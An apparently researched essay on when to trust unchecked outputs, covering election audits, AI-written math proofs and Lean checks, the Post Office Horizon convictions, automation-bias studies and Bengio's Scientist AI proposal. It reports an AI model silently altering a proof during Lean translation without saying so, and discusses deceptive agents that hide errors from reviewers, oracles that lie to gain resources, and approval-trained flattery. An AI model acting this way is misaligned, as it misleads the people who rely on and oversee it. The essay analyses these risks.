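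Suppose the scanners keep a record of how they read each ballot, and anyone can confirm that the records add up to the reported totals. Switching one vote from Baker to Adams changes the margin by two, so a false lead of 10,000 requires at least 5,000 wrong records. If Adams did not win, at least 5 per cent of the records are therefore wrong. By the formula for a clean test, the audit can stop if 59 ballots drawn at random all match their records. If any do not, the auditors draw more. With a margin of 2 percentage points, a wrong result would require at least 1 per cent of the records to be wrong, so the sample grows to 299.

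Older scanners may keep no record of individual ballots, so auditors can only see which candidate each sampled ballot favours. They can start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.1 for every Adams ballot and by 0.9 for every Baker ballot, and confirm the result if the score reaches 20. In a tied election, each ballot is as likely to raise the score by a tenth as to lower it by a tenth. The score then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, and has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If Adams has 55 per cent of the vote, the audit takes about 600 ballots on average. If he has 51 per cent and the auditors use 1.02 and 0.98 instead, it takes about 15,000.

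Neither sample has to grow with the number of voters. Errors that change the winner of an election with a 10-point margin must be common, unlike catastrophic failures in airliners, so a sample of a few dozen ballots will probably include one. The audit shows only that the scanners probably reported the right winner this time, not that they are reliable.

This kind of audit also depends on the paper ballots. Officials have to keep them safe and draw the sample unpredictably. Colorado, the first American state to run such audits statewide, rolls ten-sided dice in public to make the draw unpredictable. The ballots must also show what voters chose, and at polling places where a touchscreen prints the ballot, voters may not notice an error. Matthew Bernhard and colleagues (2020) ran a mock election in Michigan with machines that changed one vote on every printout. Without prompting, only 40 per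 cent of participants looked over their ballots, and 6.6 per cent told a poll worker that something was wrong. An audit of those printouts would have confirmed the altered votes.

### Proofs written by AI

Mathematics might seem ideal for using an untrusted source, because a proof checker can verify a proof of any theorem, as multiplication verified Cole's factors. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, most of them produced by an AI model it had not released. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Many of the proofs came with versions in Lean, a language whose checker verifies every step. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI warned that some of the proofs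 without Lean versions could contain errors.

A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. It also revised 14 more. In Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the mathematician Alex Townsend says that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Quanta Magazine reports that about a third of the results had formal proofs. By late November, the repository listed formal proofs for about 42 per cent of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

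For the rest, someone has to read the proofs, which can be slow. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) mentions a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. She asked ChatGPT about the release, and it dismissed at least one high-profile result as a hallucination. That was also an unchecked answer from an AI, so it is weak evidence about whether the result is correct.

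A Lean proof deserves much more confidence, but people still have to find out what it proves. Lean's keyword "sorry" lets an author leave a step unproved. When OpenAI published ten earlier results in August, the repository reported no uses of it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). That rules out steps skipped with "sorry", but the checker would also accept a complete proof of the wrong theorem. Lean's public leaderboard deals with this by having people review each problem before anyone submits a solution. A program then checks the solutions, regardless of who wrote them.

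A correct theorem can also have an incorrect written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave an AI model an incorrect proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, but the true value is 1. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without reporting the change, and Lean accepted the result. The Lean proof is valid, but the original proof is still wrong.

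Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's most famous result, a claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model took about 88 hours to solve the problem and another 17 to formalize and verify the proof. In one step, the paper controls m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another, whereas the closest Lean result needs m + 5 and so proves less. The group accepts that the Lean code establishes the theorem and does not claim that the paper is wrong. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The mismatch probably doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true,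 but a mathematician who borrows the stronger step from the paper would be relying on something Lean has not verified.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could faithfully translate every mathematical text into Lean, because resolving the ambiguities in such texts is in general harder than any problem a computer can solve. People can still compare a particular paper with its Lean version, as Bastounis and colleagues did, although they found the work slow.

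None of these checks is possible if the proof is secret. In late October, OpenAI said its model had solved part of another famous problem, about Yang–Mills theory in physics, but it withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examined it. Until the proof is published, outsiders have to rely on OpenAI and the committee.

Formal proofs are becoming much faster to produce. Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days in September to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in about 13 million lines of code, and Quanta Magazine reports that by November the company could do it in 30 hours. If proofs about software speed up in the same way, the main obstacle will be deciding what to prove, rather than the 20 person-years of work that seL4 took.

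### Tasks without a cheap check

A good answer is easy to check when it comes with evidence that it is good. Anyone can confirm that a school timetable puts no teacher in two rooms at once, or that a delivery route is shorter than 300 kilometres. Confirming that no shorter route exists is usually much harder, because the route does not show what the program overlooked. For the same reason, a radiologist can quickly examine a spot that a program has marked on a scan, but has to read the whole scan to confirm that there was nothing to mark.

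Sampling helps when there are many similar items and only widespread errors matter. A firm that has a program enter 100,000 invoices can check a few hundred by hand and estimate how many are wrong. It will probably miss a single invoice with an extra zero, even though that error might matter most.

Some answers take as much work to check as to produce. A lawyer who wants to be sure that a summary of a 600-page contract leaves out nothing important has to read the contract. The same was true of new mathematics before formalization became practical. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI said the correctness of its proof attempts was hard to establish without expert review. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* adds that AI systems can make mistakes no human expert would make, so reviewers cannot look only in the usual places.

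Other checks come too late. A forecast for Friday is easy to check on Saturday, but by then the check can only add to the forecaster's record, not help anyone decide whether to sail on Friday. An agent that deletes files or sends money may do damage before anyone checks its actions, unless it has to submit its plan for review first.

For many tasks, nobody can write the specification that a proof needs. Engineers can prove that a driverless car will stop in time if a pedestrian is 40 metres ahead and the brakes perform as assumed. They can't prove that the car will recognise every pedestrian, because no one can define in terms of camera pixels what a pedestrian looks like, with or without an umbrella, in rain or low sun. They still have to judge how well the car does this by counting crashes over the miles it drives.

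## Relying by default, in court and in practice

When an answer is hard to check, people have to decide whether to accept it unchecked. A shop assistant can accept the till's total unless a customer objects, or she can add up the prices herself first. In court, the burden of proof determines whether a computer's output is accepted by default. When a prosecutor produces a computer record showing that money is missing, English law has at times required her to show that the computer was working, and at other times required the defendant to give some reason to think it was not.

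### From proof to presumption

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 put the burden on whoever wanted to use a computer record as evidence. As quoted in the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the section barred a court from accepting a statement in a computer-produced document unless that party showed there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use of the computer had made it inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at the time, or that any fault had not affected the document.

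This requirement was often easy to satisfy, though it sounds strict. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills had been working. The judges held that she could give this evidence without being a computer expert.

In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. It thought that most computer errors were either obvious at once or caused by someone typing in the wrong data, and that certifying complex systems was becoming impractical. The repeal took effect in 2000. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. If a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it was working.

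Judges had long made the same presumption about mechanical devices. In the 1960s, for example, the Court of Appeal applied it to traffic lights. That was reasonable, because people would soon complain about lights that showed green in every direction, so a lack of complaints is evidence that they work. But when an accounting program wrongly reports a shortfall, the figure looks like any other, and the person best placed to complain about it is the one suspected of theft.

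### The Horizon convictions

In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Sub-postmasters, who ran most of the branches as their own businesses, had to cover any losses the Post Office held them responsible for. Courts later convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and related offences in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office itself brought about 700 of the prosecutions.

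One of Horizon's faults came to light at Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015. The manager tried to record a delivery of £8,000 in cash, but the screen did not respond, so the manager pressed the key again. Horizon recorded four deliveries of £8,000 each, and the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

More than 500 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office. In December 2019, in *Bates v Post Office (No 6)*, the High Court found that the original version of Horizon was not remotely robust and that the version introduced in 2010 also had significant faults. Bugs had created false shortfalls, and Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

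### Why the presumption was hard to rebut

To rebut the presumption, a sub-postmaster needed evidence that Horizon could go wrong, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of it. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, which the Post Office resisted disclosing even in the civil case. Many sub-postmasters also recall the Post Office telling them that nobody else was having trouble with the system. If they had known about one another, they could have pointed to hundreds of similar complaints.

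Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went on trial in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers asked repeatedly for more data about Horizon's performance and argued that she could not have a fair trial without it. The case went ahead, the jury convicted her of theft, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction 11 years later.

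The presumption also relied on the wrong success rate. Suppose there are 10,000 branches, and in one year the software creates a false shortfall at 50 of them while dishonest staff cause a real one at 30. The software has made no such error at 99.5 per cent of branches, so it usually works. But 50 of the 80 branches with a reported shortfall, or about 63 per cent, have lost no money. A court sees only cases in which the computer has reported a loss, so it needs to know how often those reports are right.

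When the Court of Appeal quashed the 39 convictions, it said that the Post Office had in effect sought to reverse the burden of proof. A prosecutor normally has to prove that something is missing, but the Post Office had treated a shortfall in an unreliable system's accounts as a real loss and left defendants to show that there had been none.

### Whether the presumption did the harm

In January 2025, the UK government's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* blamed the miscarriages of justice mainly on deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence, rather than on the presumption. It added that changing the presumption could not stop someone from misleading a court.

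This argument has considerable merit. Prosecutors already had a duty to disclose material that might help the defence, and a defendant who had seen the error log could have rebutted the presumption. If the Post Office was prepared to breach that duty, it might also have found someone to assure a court that Horizon was working.

But the burden of proof affects who loses when nobody investigates. Under the presumption, a prosecutor who never asks the supplier about faults is in a stronger position than one who asks and finds some. If she had to prove the system was reliable, failing to ask would weaken her case. The government partly accepted this when it said changing the presumption could put more onus on the party supplying the evidence.

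It also worries that a stricter rule would slow trials. The justice minister Baroness Levitt told the House of Lords in March 2026 that an estimated 90 per cent of criminal cases involve computer evidence, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 10 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 10th Mar 2026* (2026). Most of this evidence, such as security footage or hospital notes, is uncontroversial. In rape and domestic abuse cases, prosecutors often rely on messages sent over social media. If they had to prove in every case that the platform's computers were working, they would need statements that British police cannot compel foreign companies to provide, and some cases might collapse.

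Baroness Kidron, a campaigner on technology law, drew the opposite conclusion. In Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, she asks how the law can leave computer evidence unexamined if it is going to be so pervasive. Both have a point, because computer evidence matters far more in some cases than in others. If two people agree that they exchanged certain messages, proving that the platform's servers were working would waste time, but if the only sign of a theft is a number that a program calculated, an error could send an innocent person to prison. As with the climber's regulator, whether a check is worth the trouble depends on how much harm it could prevent.

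### Attempts at reform since 2025

From 21 January to 15 April 2025, the government invited evidence on the presumption. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud detector, and to exclude evidence that a device merely captures, such as photographs, text messages and breathalyser readings.

The line between generating and capturing information is less clear than it looks. A breathalyser generates its result by measuring the breath and calculating a number, which can be enough to convict a driver. A better reason for treating it differently from Horizon is that the machines used for evidence in drink-driving cases need official approval and check their own calibration against a known sample. Independent testing is what matters, and the distinction between generating and capturing is only a rough guide to whether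 a device has had it.

In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to bring back section 69, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* records. She withdrew it and proposed a narrower one in March. This would have abolished the presumption but let courts accept computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

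Levitt replied that responses to the government's call for evidence showed no consensus on whether there was even a problem, and that experts who wanted reform could not agree on what counted as computer evidence. She feared that a statute would be hard to correct if Parliament got it wrong. Instead, she promised that the Lord Chancellor would invite the committee that writes the rules of criminal procedure to develop safeguards and ensure "enhanced disclosure" where computer-generated evidence could determine an issue in the case. Chakrabarti then withdrew her amendment, so the presumption remained.

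The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee discussed the potentially severe consequences of requiring proof in every case, then at the same meeting approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate (*Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026*, 2026). The minutes describe the rules as promoting compliance with two existing sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. The committee's *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026) does not mention computer evidence.

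One of those two sections, section 129, concerns machine-generated statements that depend on information from people. It requires proof that the information was accurate but preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set up. Rules that only enforced this section would not have helped at Dalmellington, where the manager entered the right amount and Horizon counted it four times.

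### Which reform would have helped

Three people whose convictions are now in dispute had the protection of section 69. Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture, which the Post Office distributed on floppy disks. Steve Marston, a sub-postmaster in Bury, had kept paper accounts since 1973 without problems, he said. After he switched to Capture, he could not explain a shortfall of nearly £80,000, and in 1997 a court convicted him of theft and false accounting. Patricia Owen's solicitors commissioned a computing consultancy, which identified several faults in Capture that users would not necessarily notice. A jury still convicted her of theft in 1998. Narinder Aujla went to prison that year in a case involving £10,000.

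The Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, has referred all three convictions to the Court of Appeal. It announced Aujla's referral in November 2026 in *Third Post Office ‘Capture’ conviction referred by CCRC*. The CCRC cited an investigation by the consultancy Kroll, which found a reasonable likelihood that Capture could create shortfalls, and argued that prosecuting Aujla may have been an abuse of process.

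The Post Office is contesting Owen's and Marston's appeals, although its chairman told MPs in January that Parliament should overturn all the Capture convictions, as Computer Weekly's *Post Office to contest Capture conviction appeal despite chairman support for overturning* reports. It says it is following legal advice and that its role is to assist the court. The court refused its request for two more months to respond to Marston's appeal, according to Computer Weekly's *Court of Appeal rejects Post Office Capture case delay request*.

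There may be other cases. On 21 October 2026, the government announced an independent investigation of other software that the Post Office used before Horizon. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* also reports that more than 14,000 people have received over £1.7 billion in compensation for Horizon, and that payments for Capture so far exceed £9 million.

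The Capture cases weaken the argument for simply restoring section 69, because all three convictions date from when it was in force. A witness could satisfy the section by saying that the machine seemed to be working, so it gave little protection against faults that users could not see.

*Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2021) makes a more promising proposal. It was written by lawyers and computer scientists, including Bev Littlewood, whose work with Strigini showed how much testing a claim of reliability requires. Under the proposal, whoever relies on the evidence would first disclose standard information about the system, including its known bugs, the changes made to it and any audit results. If that information gave grounds for doubt, the same party would then have to prove that the faults had not affected the evidence.

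The first stage takes little extra work for a well-run system, because its developers need a list of bugs anyway. It also gives defendants a way to challenge a system they can't access, a problem Kidron raised with the minister in March. Chakrabarti's second amendment would have let defendants challenge the evidence, but it left the procedure to be set in the courts' rules. Enhanced disclosure could achieve much the same as the first stage if the rules specify exactly what prosecutors must hand over. Letting prosecutors judge what is relevant would repeat the arrangement that failed with Horizon.

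Disclosing known bugs does not reveal unknown ones, and the list may be short only because nobody looked very hard. The court would also need to know how many people used the system, how they reported faults, and whether anyone investigated the reports. Lord Arbuthnot, who campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told the Lords that France, Germany and India all demand more proof than England does and that their criminal courts still function. These comparisons are encouraging but not conclusive, because he was relying on a letter from Levitt, who said that they needed more work.

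PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in criminal justice, calls both section 69 and the presumption outdated. AI adds a further difficulty. A face recognition program deals in probabilities, so it can work exactly as its developers intended and still name the wrong man. The court therefore needs to know how often the program is wrong about photographs as dark and blurred as the one in the case, rather than whether it was "operating properly".

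### Automation bias

Judges and jurors who presume that a computer is right are following a legal rule, but people often do the same without one. Psychologists call this automation bias, in which people use a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information themselves. It leads to errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which someone follows the machine's advice even though other evidence available to them shows that it is wrong.

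Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick produced both in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). In a simulated flying task, 80 students tracked a target while watching a set of gauges. Half of them also had a computerised aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. The aid then failed to announce some events and gave wrong advice about others.

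When the aid gave no advice, the students who had it responded correctly to about 59 per cent of events, compared with 97 per cent of the same events for students without an aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges in front of them contradicted it.

We can use these figures to estimate when such an aid is worth having. Suppose that people without one notice 97 per cent of events, and that people with one notice every event it announces but only 59 per cent of those it misses. If the aid misses a share m of events, its users notice 1 − 0.41m of them, which is more than 97 per cent only if m is below about 7 per cent. People using an aid that misses one event in ten would therefore notice fewer events than people without one, even if the aid never raised a false alarm.

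The volunteers were students with nothing at stake, but professionals make similar mistakes. In a related 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots in a simulator whose computer falsely reported an engine fire. Pilots shut down the engine although the other instruments showed nothing wrong, and many later remembered signs of fire that had not been there.

Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues ran a similar test with a chatbot in 2025. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors had sound advice for every case, while the other half had advice in which the researchers had planted errors on three cases.

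The doctors given sound advice scored about 85 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty advice scored about 73 per cent, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. This difference probably understates the effect of a wrong answer, because the second group received sound advice on the other three cases. If the whole difference came from the altered cases, the doctors scored about 28 points lower on those. The study was small, and nobody's health depended on the answers, so the figures may not apply in a hospital. Still, the faulty advice lowered the doctors' scores even though they knew that chatbots make mistakes.

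Expertise gives some protection against a system's mistakes. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with the help of what they said was an AI system. When the system suggested the right category, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80 per cent of the time. When it suggested a wrong one, the least experienced were correct about 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced about 46 per cent. On these figures, a hospital that relies on its senior radiologists to catch the system's mistakes would find that they miss more than half of them.

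Deferring to a machine is not always a bias. If a program is right 99 per cent of the time and its user 80 per cent, she will usually do better by following it when they disagree. The students went wrong by following the aid when they had better evidence in front of them.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

People often respond to an imperfect machine by having someone watch over it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this often fails. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to make sure the automation is working. But Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it.

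An alarm could alert the operator, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. The operator could be required to keep a written log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the machine makes decisions because it can process more information than a person can, or process it faster, nobody can check those decisions as they happen.

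Operators also lose skill when they seldom control a process by hand, yet they have to take over in unusual conditions that the machine can't handle. They then need to be more skilled than ordinary operators. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

Later experiments support her claim. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers do three flying tasks at once, one of which was to supervise an automatic system that monitored an engine. Volunteers noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82 per cent when it alternated between high and low reliability. People who only had to supervise the system did well in either case, so the volunteers with three tasks missed failures because their attention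 was limited. Constant reliability gave them a reason to focus on the other tasks.

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search images for tools, a task resembling baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. The rarer tools were no harder to see, but the volunteers had got used to answering that there was no tool.

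As a machine improves, the person checking it may catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose a program makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions and a reviewer catches 90 per cent of them, so ten get through. A better version makes only 20 errors, but the reviewer now catches only half of them, so ten still get through. Multiplying the new program's error rate by the share of errors the reviewer used to miss would therefore underestimate the combined failure rate.

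### What improves calibrated reliance

Telling people to be careful has limited effect. When Skitka, Mosier and colleagues gave volunteers training that explicitly covered automation bias, the volunteers followed wrong advice less often but missed just as many events that the aid had not announced. Working in pairs did not help. Holding people accountable for their accuracy reduced both kinds of error, probably because it gave them a reason to look at the gauges.

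Letting people experience a system's failures seems to reduce overreliance more than describing them does. In 2008, Jennifer Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained engineering students to run a simulated life-support system with the help of a program that diagnosed faults. Some students saw wrong diagnoses during training, while others only heard that the program could be wrong. Those who had seen it fail checked its diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards, though even they did not check everything they should have.

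Seeing a machine fail can also make people rely on it too little. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even when those who watched had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They forgave the human's mistakes more readily. Training should therefore show people how often and in what circumstances a machine fails, not just that it can.

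Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explaining an AI system's recommendations made people more likely to accept them, whether or not they were correct. Showing how confident the system is in each answer has a better record. In a 2020 study by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy, people followed the system more when its confidence was high and less when it was low. Their decisions did not become more accurate overall, apparently because they tended to find the same cases difficult as the system did, and people can improve on a system's answers only when they have information the system lacks.

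Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways to do this with 199 volunteers, such as asking for a decision first or making them wait for the AI's suggestion. Volunteers using these designs accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who got the suggestion and an explanation straight away, but they liked the designs less. A company that chooses the version its customers prefer may therefore choose the one that leads to more mistakes.

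Because weapons are rare in luggage, airport X-ray machines occasionally add the image of one to an ordinary bag, then display a message that it was a test. This gives screeners more to find and shows how often they miss a threat. An accounts office could test its reviewers in the same way. Suppose a supervisor slips 50 false entries into 1,000 invoices that a program has processed, and the reviewer finds 40 of them, or 80 per cent. If she also finds eight of the program's own errors, there were probably about ten in total, of which she missed about two. This estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble the real ones.

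Reviewers are sometimes more useful when they check selected decisions instead of approving every one. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve the results when the people were better than the AI to begin with, and to worsen them when the AI was better. If a program reads routine scans more accurately than the doctors who check it, the doctors might do more good by concentrating on scans unlike those it was tested on, and on patients whose symptoms do not fit its answer.

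## Whether a powerful system without goals is safer to rely on

Planted errors show how many of a program's mistakes a reviewer misses, because the program did not choose where to make them. A dishonest bookkeeper would choose. If he knew that the reviewer read only invoices above £500 closely, he would keep his false ones below that amount, and she could find every large planted error without finding any of his. This difference suggests an argument that a system without goals is safer to rely on:

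1. Deception and concealment serve goals.
2. A system without goals therefore has no reason to deceive anyone or hide its mistakes.
3. When it fails, the failure is not aimed at its users and is no more likely because nobody is watching.
4. Its record is therefore honest evidence of how it will behave in similar conditions.

A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too low has the same error whether its owner, her doctor or the shop that tests it is using it. But a person who wants to hide her weight can choose to give a false number only when it matters.

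Things without goals can still mislead if something has selected them for doing so. Some orchids have flowers that look and smell like female bees. The orchids have no goals, but those that fooled more males left more descendants. Developers who train a chatbot on its users' approval select its answers in a similar way, so if users like flattery, they will get more of it whether or not the chatbot has a goal. A system can also serve its maker's goals, like the app that leaves its users' savings in a poor account. So even if a system has no goals of its own, we need to know what its makers selected it for before relying on it.

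### What goodwill adds in unforeseen cases

A system without goals also lacks the goal of helping. A cleaner who arrives to vacuum a flat and finds an elderly man collapsed in the hall will call an ambulance, even though her contract does not mention this. A robot vacuum will steer round him, finish the floor and record the job as successful. Goodwill, which Baier made central to trust, is valuable here because people who have it respond to emergencies without anyone having to list them in advance.

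Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, gives the example of a targeting system that finds and hits enemy vehicles very reliably but never takes account of civilians nearby. The laws of war often require soldiers not to strike, so a system that strikes less reliably may be better if it holds back when those laws require it. If testers had counted only hits, the first system's record would be accurate and excellent, but it would contain no information about the risk to civilians.

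How much this matters depends on how common unforeseen cases are and how badly they can go. Suppose they make up one case in 1,000, and that a well-meaning person gets 2 per cent of ordinary cases and 20 per cent of unforeseen ones wrong, while a machine gets 0.5 per cent and 90 per cent wrong. The machine makes far fewer mistakes, about 0.6 per 100 cases compared with the person's 2. But if a mistake in an unforeseen case does 100 times as much harm as one in an ordinary case, the machine does more than twice as much harm as the person.

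Neither argument depends on whether the system has feelings. Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, bluffed because bluffing helped it win, and presumably felt nothing. The man in the hall needs help from someone or something that gives weight to his survival and knows what to do. A robot with the goal of keeping people alive could call the ambulance without feeling sorry for him, whereas a distressed dog might only bark. Goals can make a system act better in an emergency, but they can also give it a reason to deceive.

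### Tools and agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that people could have very capable AI without this risk. He distinguished agents from what he called "tool AI", such as Google Maps. Google Maps works out a good route and displays it, but the driver decides whether to take it, whereas an agent would work out the route and then drive.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute Karnofsky was criticising, replied that the route-planning example was too easy. A driver can judge a route because she already knows what matters about it, such as how long it takes. A plan for curing a disease might have millions of consequences, and a tool would have to pick out the few worth showing her. To do that well, it would need to represent what people care about, which is also much of the difficulty in building a safe agent.

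The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that even if tools are safe, people will turn them into agents, because agents are more useful. A trading firm that waits for someone to approve each trade will lose money to one that does not. Agents may also learn faster, because they can choose which data to collect.

K. Eric Drexler was more hopeful in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which described a future with many separate AI services instead of one general agent. One service might translate documents, another might design chips, and others might help develop new services. Each would have a limited task and need no aims beyond it.

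So far, the market has moved in the direction Gwern predicted. AI companies now sell agents that write software and operate websites for their customers. Even Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist behind the most developed recent proposal for AI without goals, accepted in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the world is demanding agents.

### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio calls his proposal Scientist AI and founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. In *Introducing LawZero*, he compares Scientist AI to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without behaving like one. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formal argument for the system's safety.

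Developers usually train a chatbot to imitate human writing and then reward it for answers people like. Bengio thinks both steps can introduce goals that nobody chose, such as self-preservation, which is common in people and therefore in what they write. The core of Scientist AI is instead a predictor that takes a statement y and some context x, and returns the probability that y is true. Its target is

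Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where P₀ is a broad starting view of how the world might work and Dₙ is a fixed set of n records. The target is thus the probability that someone would reach by starting from P₀ and updating correctly on all the records.

Most of the records come from things people wrote, which may be false. Bengio and colleagues therefore want a program to rewrite each one as "someone claimed X", with its source and date. They reserve plain "X" for measurements, proved theorems, the results of computations, and hypotheses whose truth is unknown. During training, the predictor must explain why people made their claims, and one candidate explanation is always that the claim is true. If many people write that the Earth is flat, a better explanation may be that they belong to a group that shares a false belief.

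How often people say something can differ from how likely it is to be true. Suppose 70 per cent of used cars have never been in an accident. All the sellers of those cars say so, but so do 80 per cent of people selling cars that have crashed. A program that imitates sellers will then say "no accidents" 94 per cent of the time. If a buyer asks how likely it is that a car described this way has had no accident, the right answer is 0.7/0.94, or about 74 per cent, but a system that has learned only what sellers say may answer 94 per cent.

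### Consequence invariance

A predictor could still learn to influence events if its training rewarded it for the results. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that earlier work on AI oracles, systems that only answer questions, had assumed developers would reward them for making accurate predictions in the future. Such a system might give false answers now to get more computing power later, or to make the world simpler and so easier to predict.

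Consequence invariance is meant to prevent this. Developers may adjust the predictor only according to how well it fits the fixed data, not according to what happened after people used its answers. They also may not choose between two versions by comparing their performance in use. The predictor can still forecast what an action would cause, but training doesn't reward it for causing anything. The orchid and the flattering chatbot both fail to meet this condition.

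Formally, a predictor is invariant if, whenever two possible futures are equally likely given the predictor's information, swapping them swaps its answers and changes nothing else. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a point that moves along a line, one step left or right at a time, where the published forecast affects the odds of each step. An invariant predictor has to treat left and right as mirror images. It therefore cannot push the point towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to push just as hard towards −5 when the point was on the other side of zero. It could still push the point towards zero, which is its own mirror image, so invariance rules out only some kinds of steering.

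Before releasing an answer, separate code called a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold α, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). With α set at 1, it would withhold an answer that raises the chance of harm from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, because that adds about 2.3 to the log-odds.

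The same code handles self-fulfilling predictions. If voters follow a respected system's forecast, either "Adams will win" or "Baker will win" might come true, depending on which one the system publishes. The code has to choose between them by stated rules that people can audit, so that the choice does not depend on a hidden preference.

### Why a dangerous predictor should be rare

Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues count a predictor as dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. They group predictors by how far they are from the target. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training increases that share within a group. Then, at every stage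 of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

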